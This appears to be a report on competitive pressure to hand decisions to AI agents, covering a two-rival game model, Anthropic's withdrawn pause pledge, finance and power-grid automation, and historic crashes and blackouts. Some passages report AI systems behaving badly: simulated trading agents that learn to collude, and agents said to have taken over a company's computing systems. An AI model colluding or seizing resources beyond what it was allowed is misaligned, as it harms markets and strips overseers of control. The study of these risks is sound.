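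Other experts share this expectation. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning to the US Senate that people may lose control of AI by "gradually handing it over". They explain that decision-makers, particularly in the military, may fear falling behind less hesitant competitors. Such statements are better evidence of what people believe about their rivals than of what the rivals will do, though those beliefs can matter a great deal.

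### A game with two rivals

In a simple model, two rivals, such as banks or armies, each choose whether to keep human approval or delegate to AI agents. If both keep approval, each gets 3 points. If only one delegates, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both delegate, each gets 2, because neither has an advantage and both have given up some control. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real bank or army.

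Delegating is always the better choice. It earns 4 instead of 3 against a rival that keeps approval, and 2 instead of 1 against a rival that delegates. So both delegate and get 2, although both would get 3 if they kept approval.

Aschenbrenner describes a real problem of this sort at AI companies. Security measures that slowed one company's research by 10% might hurt its ability to compete. But he thinks the United States would be better off if every company accepted the delay, because otherwise China could steal everything they discover. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, and expects the government to eventually demand better security from all the companies.

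Now suppose delegating has a private cost, L, which might come from fines, lawsuits or accidents. A bank that delegates then gets 4 − L or 2 − L, depending on what its competitor does. If L is greater than 1, a bank does better by keeping approval, whatever its competitor does. The cautious bank doesn't need to trust its competitor, because the competitor would also be worse off if it delegated.

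Suppose falling behind threatens survival, so that a side that keeps approval while the other delegates gets −5 instead of 1. If the rival delegates, delegating is now better when L is less than 7, because 2 − L is then greater than −5. If the rival keeps approval, delegating is still better only when L is less than 1. When L is between 1 and 7, each side does best by copying the other.

| Version of the game | Your payoff if the rival keeps approval | Your payoff if the rival delegates | Your better reply |
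|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | Keep: 3; delegate: 4 | Keep: 1; delegate: 2 | Always delegate |
| Private cost L | Keep: 3; delegate: 4 − L | Keep: 1; delegate: 2 − L | Keep approval if L is above 1 |
| Private cost L, and falling behind threatens survival | Keep: 3; delegate: 4 − L | Keep: −5; delegate: 2 − L | Copy the rival if L is between 1 and 7 |

This last version can trap both sides. If L is 4, each side gets −2 when both delegate, which is worse than the 3 each gets when both keep approval. But neither side has a reason to restore approval alone, because it would then get −5.

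A little suspicion can also be enough to make a side delegate. If the private cost L is 2, a side does better by delegating once it thinks the chance that its rival will delegate is above one in six. The general threshold is (L − 1)/6, which rises to one half when L is 4. A higher private cost therefore makes trust easier to maintain, as does any inspection that shows each side what the other is doing. Agreements and verification can therefore decide the outcome here, whereas in the basic game both sides would want to break an agreement even if they trusted each other.

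### Why firms and armies may differ

A bank that falls behind usually has time to recover. It might lose customers for a year and then buy the software its competitor uses. A government can also raise L for every bank in the country at once, for example through liability and insurance rules. Ordinary business therefore seems closest to the second version of the game, although a bank that is losing deposits quickly could be in the third.

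Banks would have trouble reaching such an agreement on their own. If they all promised to keep using clerks to approve payments slowly, their customers would pay for it, and the promise might look like a cartel. A regulator could impose the same rule more easily.

States have no regulator above them, and a state that loses a war may not get another chance. If a weapon arrives too fast for anyone to approve a response, requiring approval could do a state great harm. The −5 therefore seems more plausible for armies than for banks. But armies that delegate also risk serious harm to themselves, since a faulty system could kill their own soldiers or start a war nobody wanted.

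In Critch's "flash war", two countries set up systems to detect an attack and retaliate automatically with everything they have, and one malfunction kills everyone. The game leaves out this harm to both countries, which means that keeping human approval on one side gives only limited protection. In another version, people on both sides have to order the retaliation, and one team receives a false alarm and gives the order, with the same result. Human approval does little good if the person approving sees only what the faulty machine reports.

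### Are companies under this pressure yet?

Business surveys offer a rough test. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

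But the share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to profit, measured as earnings before interest and tax, was 37%, about the same as the year before. Only about 6% called the effect significant and attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI, and that share had not grown either. About a fifth said operating costs had limited their use of AI.

Large companies are clearly adopting agents, but it is less clear that competition is forcing them to. They might be adopting agents that don't yet pay because they fear falling behind, expect profits later or are following a fashion. Flat profits would not refute the two-rival game, because competitors that all delegate gain no advantage over one another. Respondents did commonly report that AI had helped set their organisation apart from competitors. But if companies without agents were already losing badly, more small companies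 would probably be rushing to adopt them.

The survey also measures something broader than delegation, because Tinkoff and colleagues define agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". A system that prepares a payment and waits for a clerk could meet that definition. Most of this use is also far from running critical systems. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that, in the same survey, 12% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in IT and only 3% in manufacturing.

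AI has also reduced workforces less often than survey respondents expected. In the previous year's survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the coming year, but only about half that share now report that it did.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

The AI company Anthropic is a more direct example of an institution weakening a cautious promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safety measures each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic made this pledge without waiting for its competitors to do the same. But from version 2.0, in October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another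 leading developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures.

Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026. The company explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reported in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). In a statement to Business Insider, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (quoted in Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*).

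These reasons closely match the defenders' argument. Anthropic had made an unusually clear promise, and abandoned it because keeping it unilaterally looked pointless or harmful. But a company that wants to keep selling new models has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi thought it was oversimplified, though not wrong, to attribute the change to competitive pressure. He reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't.

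Anthropic's decision suggests that a promise is fragile when a company can drop it with few consequences and its competitors never made it. It does not show that developers can never stop, since some paused training later in 2026 after safety incidents. The pledge also covered the development of AI models, and a bank deciding whether to replace its clerks is in a different position.

### When do competitors accept limits?

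Anthropic complained in part that nobody else had to stop. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

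Some common limits already exist. GovAI reports that voluntary company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, which apply to competitors as well. The two American laws mainly cover how companies develop and release models, while the EU's AI Act also covers how organisations use AI. It requires organisations using high-risk systems, which include safety components used in managing electricity supply, to assign people to oversee them. Critch cites earlier policy research showing that competition has sometimes produced a race to the top on safety standards, or to the middle, and that industries are likely to differ. But a country with looser rules might still attract business, as in Critch's story.

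Rivals can also accept limits when they have a common enemy. Aschenbrenner describes how the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues in 1940 to keep their work on nuclear fission secret. Enrico Fermi objected angrily but eventually agreed not to publish his measurements of graphite. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, had no published result to check against, and chose a different material, which set back their bomb project. The American physicists gave up scientific credit to win a race, so their example is a poor model for slowing one down.

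In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors check. Armies can therefore accept limits even when they distrust each other. Limits on delegation to AI would be harder to inspect, because an army could remove the human approval step from a drone with a software update after the inspectors had left.

### Does talk of a race create one?

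Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh have objected that talk of an AI race can help create one. The last version of the game shows how this might happen. If L is 2 and each army thinks there is a one in ten chance that the other will delegate, both do best by keeping human approval. If speeches and articles persuade them that the chance is one in three, both do best by delegating, even if neither army's technology or intentions have changed.

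Ó hÉigeartaigh allows that a race could have a lasting winner. In a passage from *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that Amadori and colleagues quote, he lists the assumptions behind the strong version of that idea, including that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. He calls it plausible that AI could reach this point. But a government that takes these assumptions for granted may act as if the race had already begun.

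Defenders can reply that talking about competition did not create it. If delegation has few downsides for the side that does it and gives a real advantage, as in the basic game, both sides will delegate whatever language they use to discuss it. Keeping quiet about a rival's progress would not slow the rival down. This reply is good where the advantage is real and immediate, but weaker where each side is guessing, because calmer language and better information could then prevent a mistake.

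A government may also misjudge what would put it ahead. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that lowering safety standards to adopt AI faster may put the United States at a disadvantage against China, because adversaries could exploit weaknesses in the systems it adopts. In the game, racing to delegate would then have a high L.

### Are unreliable agents a handicap?

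Competition should also hurt institutions that delegate too early. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, warns that agents' failures can cause financial losses and breakdowns in critical processes. If the faster bank keeps sending money to the wrong accounts, its customers will return to the bank with the clerks. Delegation is then expensive for the faster bank even without a regulator, and human approval becomes a selling point.

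This is probably an important reason why many institutions have not delegated more, but the handicap shrinks as agents improve. In *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Mert Cemri and colleagues at UC Berkeley and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo studied how groups of AI agents fail, tried fixes, and built more robust systems. The Partnership on AI recommends software that watches agents and stops them or calls a person when something looks wrong. This could make agents much safer, and it would also give a bank a reason to employ fewer people to check them.

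Hendrycks's account already allows for unreliable agents, because the companies in it remove oversight only after a long period without mistakes. Such a record is good evidence of how agents perform on ordinary days, but poor evidence of how they would handle a financial panic or a cyberattack, which they may never have faced. A bank could reasonably conclude that its payment agent makes fewer errors than its clerks and still know very little about how the agent would behave in a crisis.

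Even a bank that knew this might not be careful enough. It pays for its own mistaken transfers, but if its agent also helps bring down other banks, those banks and their customers bear most of the cost.

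## How much control over finance has been delegated?

Ordinary automation already makes the fastest decisions in finance, and it has contributed to a crash. Regulated firms in Britain now use AI agents widely but rarely let them move money without a person's approval.

### Who decides today?

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell £200 million of shares. People at the fund usually take days or weeks to make that decision. Their broker then gives the order to an execution algorithm, which splits it into many small orders and sends each one in a fraction of a second. The algorithm chooses when and where to sell, but not whether to sell. Nobody approves the small orders, so firms have delegated the execution of trades almost completely, though mostly to ordinary automation.

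Delegation of trading strategy, the choice of what to buy or sell, is more mixed. High-frequency trading firms let programs choose trades in microseconds, within limits that staff set. But JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This presumably refers to newer AI systems, since large firms have used trading algorithms for years. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that human traders think agents are a long way from replacing them. They cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships, although they also have an interest in keeping their jobs.

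Because the customer is waiting at the till, a fraud detection model scores the payment in under a second and may block it without human review. Lenders can decide on small loans almost as quickly, while a committee might spend weeks on a large loan to a company. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that a third of the firms surveyed used AI to detect fraud. The most common type of AI model was gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision trees into a single prediction. Models of this type are not AI agents, although they can block payments.

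Central banks work much more slowly. The Bank of England's interest rate committee normally votes eight times a year. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, described the Bank's own use of AI to Parliament's Treasury Committee in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), and none of the uses she described lets AI make the decision. AI can help the Bank forecast economic growth and bank distress, and staff use AI assistants to summarise documents and write code. The Bank's supervisors are also exploring language models that extract data.

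| Layer | Who or what usually decides | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Order execution | Algorithms, within limits that staff set | Microseconds to seconds for each order |
| Trading strategy | Programs at high-frequency firms; people at many banks and funds | Microseconds to months |
| Fraud checks and small loans | Scoring models, with staff handling doubtful cases | Under a second to minutes |
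| Large loans | People | Days to weeks |
| Payments | Customers and fixed instructions; agents in pilots and some consumer services | Seconds to days |
| Interest rates and supervision | Officials, with some help from AI | Weeks to months |

### What do the official figures measure?

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth edition of its survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of 196 respondents, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, though Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the questions changed between the two surveys. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these firms, 80% had deployed AI agents.

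Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Most agents recommended actions for people to decide on and carry out. Even with planned deployments included, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

In the 2024 survey, 55% of all AI uses involved some automated decision-making, and 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is a share of firms rather than uses, so the two figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same.

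If the 2026 figure comes from the full responses, it represents about two firms. The number of firms is also a poor measure of how much money their agents handle, because a few large firms run many of the AI systems. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms considered most important.

Firms have gone much further in relying on the same suppliers. Lewis Silkin reports that outside companies provide 53% of the most important AI systems. Three suppliers account for 79% of reported relationships for cloud services and computing power, and three account for 54% of those for access to AI models. Only 24% of firms relied on deep technical understanding of the systems they bought, compared with 77% for systems they built. Most had not tested a plan for leaving a supplier. A bank could therefore require a person to approve every trade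 and still suffer a failure that hits many firms at once. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank saw this danger in recent Microsoft and Google cloud outages.

Hong Kong's securities regulator found that 30% of the firms it surveyed used agents and another 25% were testing them. Some of this use and testing related to trading. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, the regulator wants firms to match their controls to an agent's powers and possible impact, but does not require a person to approve every action. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey in which about 21% of financial firms had moved beyond pilots with agents. These were probably mostly financial technology companies that used agents for well-defined, repetitive tasks.

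The consulting firm EY surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders across many industries. *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports that 21% let agents initiate financial transactions. That seems high compared with the British figures, but it might include agents that reorder office supplies. About two-thirds said they could stop an agent immediately, but the survey did not test whether they could do so before the agent caused damage.

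The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, grew more concerned about AI during 2026. In 2025 it had identified four things to watch: AI in banks' and insurers' main decisions, AI in markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. The *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that threatened the system, but that the risk could grow rapidly. The committee asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

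By November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was warning that recent incidents had illustrated how hard agents are to control, both individually and in groups. The Bank also considered how agents at different institutions might react to similar information. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), this could make prices swing further and leave firms short of cash.

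The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, had raised similar concerns about common suppliers and models in 2024. In October 2025 it published a report on how authorities could monitor AI adoption. Monitoring was still at an early stage in many countries. Breeden says the Board's 2026 work includes sound practices for firms using AI.

### Agents with real money

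Surveys of regulated firms don't cover the agents that ordinary investors use. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes an investor whose Claude agents look for promising shares, check his positions before the market closes and write a weekly report. The trading platform Moomoo began offering agentic trading in April 2026. Its US chief executive estimated that agents could execute about 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year. That estimate covers only one broker, whose customers account for a small part of the market.

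Another investor, aged 19, used an agent to look for large options trades that probably came from institutions and buy alongside them. His account grew from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months. Such results are weak evidence of how most people do, because people who have just made a lot of money are more likely to talk about it.

The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes more mixed results. Jake Nesler, a software engineer, gave his agent $100,000 in simulated money. It kept choosing large, stable companies, and he had to push it repeatedly towards riskier trades. This caution is reassuring in one way, but if thousands of people start with the same model, their agents might begin by choosing the same shares.

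A scientist who studies rivers and glaciers, with no trading experience, took six days to build a system that bets on prediction markets without supervision. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, the scientist worries that regulators focus on banks while agents multiply elsewhere. The article also repeats another source's claim that bots own 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on the prediction market Polymarket, though a bot could be a simple program without AI.

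AI agents that can make payments are also arriving. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, lets a customer sign a digital mandate that authorises an agent to buy something later. For example, the mandate might cover two concert tickets, to be bought as soon as they go on sale, provided they cost less than £150. The agent can then pay without asking her again. She has delegated the purchase, but the price limit restricts how much a single mistake can cost her.

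Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, expected consumer agents to arrive "in earnest" in early 2026, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). By October, the FCA's testing programmes had received applications from several agent payment pilots. Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to develop a framework covering agents' identity, their authority and who is accountable for them. According to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, as firms and customers delegate more, risks shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. A limit on each purchase would not prevent system-wide harm if millions of agents reacted to the same news at once.

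### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in less than half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission described the crash in a joint report that September.

Markets were already falling because investors worried about Greek government debt. At 2:32 pm in New York, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its algorithm to target a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

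High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the price fell by about 3%. These traders then passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Trading volume was therefore high even though few people wanted to hold the contracts, and the fund's algorithm responded to high volume by selling faster.

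At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange's system automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. But many firms had withdrawn from trading individual shares, so some orders went through at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, with some shares trading for a cent and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index, another measure of large American companies, was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest that day.

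Most shares had returned to sensible prices by 3 pm. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades that had been made at prices more than 60% above or below their 2:40 pm levels.

No AI agent caused this crash, and researchers still argue about what did. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later admitted to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, but it is unclear how much they contributed. Even so, the crash resembles the fictional cascade of July 2028 because in both, the programs did what their owners had told them to.

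### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In the summer of 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of the firm's eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function, which was still on that server.

When the market opened at 9:30 am on 1 August, customer orders activated the old function. It kept sending orders because it no longer detected when the original orders had been filled. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers run the old function too.

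Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the trading. By then, 212 customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It had lost more than $460 million by the time it closed these positions. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six companies. Investors rescued Knight with $400 million within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

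Knight's staff had the authority to stop the software, but they lacked effective control for 45 minutes because they didn't understand what was happening. The fault might have been easier to find with an agent that could explain its actions, or harder with one that kept changing its approach.

### The controls that followed

In June 2010, US exchanges began testing circuit breakers for individual shares. If a large company's share price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in its shares stopped for five minutes. A system introduced in 2013 also prevents trades outside a price band that moves with the market.

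The older market-wide circuit breakers required a fall of at least 10%, so the flash crash did not trigger them. Since 2013, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 has stopped trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. Trading stopped under these rules four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

The SEC also adopted a rule in November 2010 that requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The checks should block orders that would exceed a firm's financial limits or that look like mistakes. The rule was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million, partly because the firm had no adequate check comparing its growing position with the amount it could afford to lose.

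Unlike many AI safety measures, circuit breakers work even if nobody understands why a program is selling. But they apply only to trading on exchanges, so they don't stop a payment agent from sending wages to the wrong people or a lending model from refusing every loan.

### How selling causes more selling

A fund that borrowed to buy shares may have to sell some when their price falls, which lowers the price further and forces another fund to sell. Algorithms that sell when prices fall can add to the decline.

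Suppose that each £1 of selling triggers another £k of selling. An initial shock of S leads to kS more, then k²S, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total is

S + kS + k²S + k³S + ... = S/(1 − k).

An initial £10 billion of selling becomes £20 billion when k is 0.5 and £100 billion when k is 0.9. A small increase in k matters much more when k is already high. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 adds £5 billion to the total, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds £100 billion. If k reaches 1, the total has no limit, so something outside the formula has to stop the selling.

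Shared models could raise k. If ten funds use different models, a fall in prices might cause two to sell and one to buy. If all ten use the same model with similar instructions, they might all sell.

A circuit breaker can interrupt this process. With k at 0.9, stopping after three further rounds would limit total selling to about £34 billion, at least for a while. If the pause gives buyers time to notice that shares are cheap, k may fall before trading resumes, but if everyone returns with the same model and instructions, the selling could continue.

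The formula leaves out a lot. It helps explain why similar agents could be dangerous, but it can't predict when they will cause a crash, because in a real market k changes from minute to minute and nobody knows its value in advance.

### Can trading agents learn to cooperate?

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several traders had useful information about an asset. The traders used reinforcement learning, which means they tried different actions and gradually favoured those that had earned more. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned higher profits than they would have by competing.

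This happened in two ways. When prices were easy to interpret, the algorithms learned something like a threat. Each held back until the price suggested that a competitor had traded aggressively, then traded aggressively too. In noisier markets, an algorithm that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck might rarely try one again. Because the others learned in the same way, they all became too cautious. This second result is a particular problem for regulators, because it shows that algorithms can apparently collude by making the same mistake.

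The experiment used fairly simple algorithms in an artificial market, so it doesn't show that real agents are doing this. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes newer research on how informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Such investors also increase k, so collusion and the danger of a crash could be connected.

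Experiments with language models have had more mixed results. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee used language models to repeat classic experiments in which traders choose between following their own information and following what others appear to be doing. The models followed the crowd less often than people had, which could make bubbles less likely. But when their instructions guided them to maximise profit, they followed the crowd when that was the best choice.

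The test also gave each model its own private information. Real agents may read the same news and rely on the same models, so they could all sell without copying one another. Breeden says the Bank of England is working with other countries on simulations to find out when trading agents behave alike and make a crisis worse. The researchers could also test whether giving the agents different goals would help.

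### Would a financial collapse be a catastrophe?

In November 2026, Stuart Russell warned that loss of control could easily spread to financial markets. He based the warning on an incident in July in which, according to his remarks in Hindustan Times, OpenAI's agents took over a large part of the company's own computing systems. Agents with similar abilities could presumably do a lot of damage if they had access to a bank's accounts. But Russell gave no probability, and causing a financial collapse would take more than breaking into a computer system.

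A stock market crash seems unlikely to be catastrophic by itself. Exchanges can close, cancel some trades and reopen the next day. Knight lost $460 million and did not survive as an independent company, but that loss was well below the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues use to separate limited harm from great damage. A worse crash could easily exceed that threshold, and people could still recover from it.

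Payments are harder to suspend. On 20 October 2014, a fault stopped the system that handles Britain's largest payments for about nine hours and delayed house purchases. The Bank of England kept the system open late and cleared the backlog. A stoppage lasting weeks could leave firms unable to pay their workers and shops unable to buy food. Staff would also have to work out which payments had gone through. If an agent had changed the records, they would need separate records they could trust to repair the damage.

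Credit can disappear even while every computer is working. In 2008, banks became afraid to lend to one another, and the damage spread to companies and workers who had no part in the original losses. Governments guaranteed deposits and put money into banks, and central banks lent on an enormous scale, but millions of people still lost their jobs. AI agents could speed up such a panic by withdrawing deposits or cutting off loans within minutes, before officials had time to meet.

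Russell has also argued that people could not simply shut down the internet to stop a dangerous AI system, because supply chains would collapse, Hindustan Times reports in *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*. AI agents that handle payments could be similarly hard to shut down if banks no longer had another way to make them. Today banks generally have people who can run the business and central banks that can lend to it, so a collapse would probably be recoverable, though it might be terrible. Recovery would be much harder if the agents also controlled the records, or if the electricity failed at the same time.

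## How much control over energy has been delegated?

Grid operators handed their fastest decisions to machines decades ago, because a grid can fail before anyone has time to read an alarm. Most of these machines follow fixed rules. In control rooms, AI mainly forecasts and advises, but elsewhere it already decides when some batteries and electric cars charge.

### Keeping the grid in balance

Electricity is hard to store in large quantities, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at every moment. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that in North America, generators turn in step and the current alternates at 60 hertz, or 60 cycles a second. If customers use more power than the stations produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Large changes in frequency can damage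 turbines.

Suppose a European grid, which runs at 50 hertz, is supplying 30 gigawatts (GW) when a 3 GW power station fails. For a moment, the other generators make up the difference by giving up some of the energy in their spinning parts. If they hold 120 gigawatt-seconds of this energy, enough to supply every customer for four seconds, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

fP/2E = (50 × 3)/(2 × 120) ≈ 0.6 hertz per second,

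where f is the frequency, P is the missing power and E is the stored energy. At that rate, it would take less than two seconds to reach 49 hertz, when European grids start cutting off customers automatically to save the rest of the system. Nobody could approve a response in that time.

| Layer | What it does | Typical speed | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Disconnect faulty lines and generators | Under 0.1 seconds to a few seconds | Fixed settings |
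| Generator and battery controls | Change output when the frequency changes | Under a second to about 30 seconds | Mostly fixed settings |
| Automatic generation control | Sends new targets to power stations | Every few seconds | A central program |
| Market dispatch | Chooses the cheapest workable mix of power stations | Often every five minutes | An optimisation program that operators can overrule |
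| Control room | Deals with failed lines, maintenance and emergencies | Minutes to days | Human operators |

People therefore make no decisions in the fastest layers, but they supervise the others and can intervene. They compensate by planning ahead. Under a rule called N-1, operators run the grid so that it would survive the sudden loss of any single important line or power station. Engineers can also read a relay's settings and calculate what it will do. Even so, fixed rules have contributed to some very large failures.

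### The alarm failure of 2003

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without warning the operators. When the main server failed at 14:41, the stalled program moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. IT staff restarted the main server and thought they had fixed the problem, but didn't check with the control room. Neighbouring companies phoned with warnings, which the operators discounted because their out-of-date screens showed nothing wrong.

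At 15:05, power lines began touching overgrown trees and disconnecting, which pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 16:05:57, a relay disconnected an overloaded line that had not touched anything, because it measured high current and low voltage, which are also the signs of a short circuit. Other relays then did the same across the region. Within seven minutes, more than 508 generating units had stopped and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada were losing power.

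Some parts of the United States had no electricity for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The task force cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States alone $4 billion to $10 billion. That is well above Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold for great damage, although the blackout involved no AI.

FirstEnergy's operators were formally in charge all afternoon, but for nearly two hours they lacked effective control because they didn't know what was happening. Once the cascade started, nobody could have stopped it by hand. The task force found that automatically cutting power to some customers in Ohio might have contained it. The blackout therefore shows that relying on software is risky, but also that more automation could help contain failures.

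### Too much voltage in Spain and Portugal

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, describes the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. Operators had earlier calmed unusual swings in the flow of power, but their measures also raised the voltage. At 12:32:57, generators in Granada disconnected. They had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and made others disconnect. Twenty-four seconds later, Spain had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco, and all of mainland Spain and Portugal was losing power.

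Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but staff had to connect it manually. About 58% of the equipment's capacity was already in use, and staff had no time to connect the rest. The automatic defences cut off customers, which helps when power is short but could not stop this kind of failure. Digital Substation, a trade website, reports that Portugal took 12 hours to restore power and Spain took 16.

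Here people were handling a task that had become too fast for them. An AI agent could do it instead, but a fixed rule that connects the equipment above a certain voltage might work just as well, and engineers could check it more easily.

### Data centres that disconnect together

On 10 July 2024, a component failed on a power line in an area of Virginia with many data centres. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, producing six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection systems cleared them all correctly.

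But the data centres had protection too. According to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets North American reliability standards, some of them counted voltage drops. After three in a minute, they typically switched to backup power until staff reconnected them to the grid. About 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand disappeared, and about 1,260 MW of it did not return for hours. The grid's frequency rose slightly and recovered in about four minutes, while operators brought the voltage down.

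Trying to reconnect a line is reasonable because many faults are brief, and so is protecting computers from an unstable supply. Together, these rules led to this correlated failure because many data centres in the same place followed similar ones.

It happened again on 22 July 2026, when PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, lost about 3,800 MW of data-centre demand, more than twice the loss in 2024. The first group of data centres to disconnect raised the voltage, which made a second group disconnect. The grid coped this time too, and PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes.

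### Learning to run a power network

Reinforcement learning, which Dou and colleagues used to train their simulated traders, could help where the grid has too many possible arrangements for engineers to write a rule for each. For example, when a line is overloaded, operators can pay power stations to change their output or reroute the power by switching connections at substations. Switching is usually cheaper, but there are far too many combinations to check them all.

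The French grid operator RTE started a series of competitions to see whether agents could learn to operate a power grid. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that the agents learn by trial and error, so they could not train on the physical grid and practised on simulated grids instead. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that these simulated grids grew from 20 power lines and 5 generators in 2019 to 59 lines and 22 generators in 2020.

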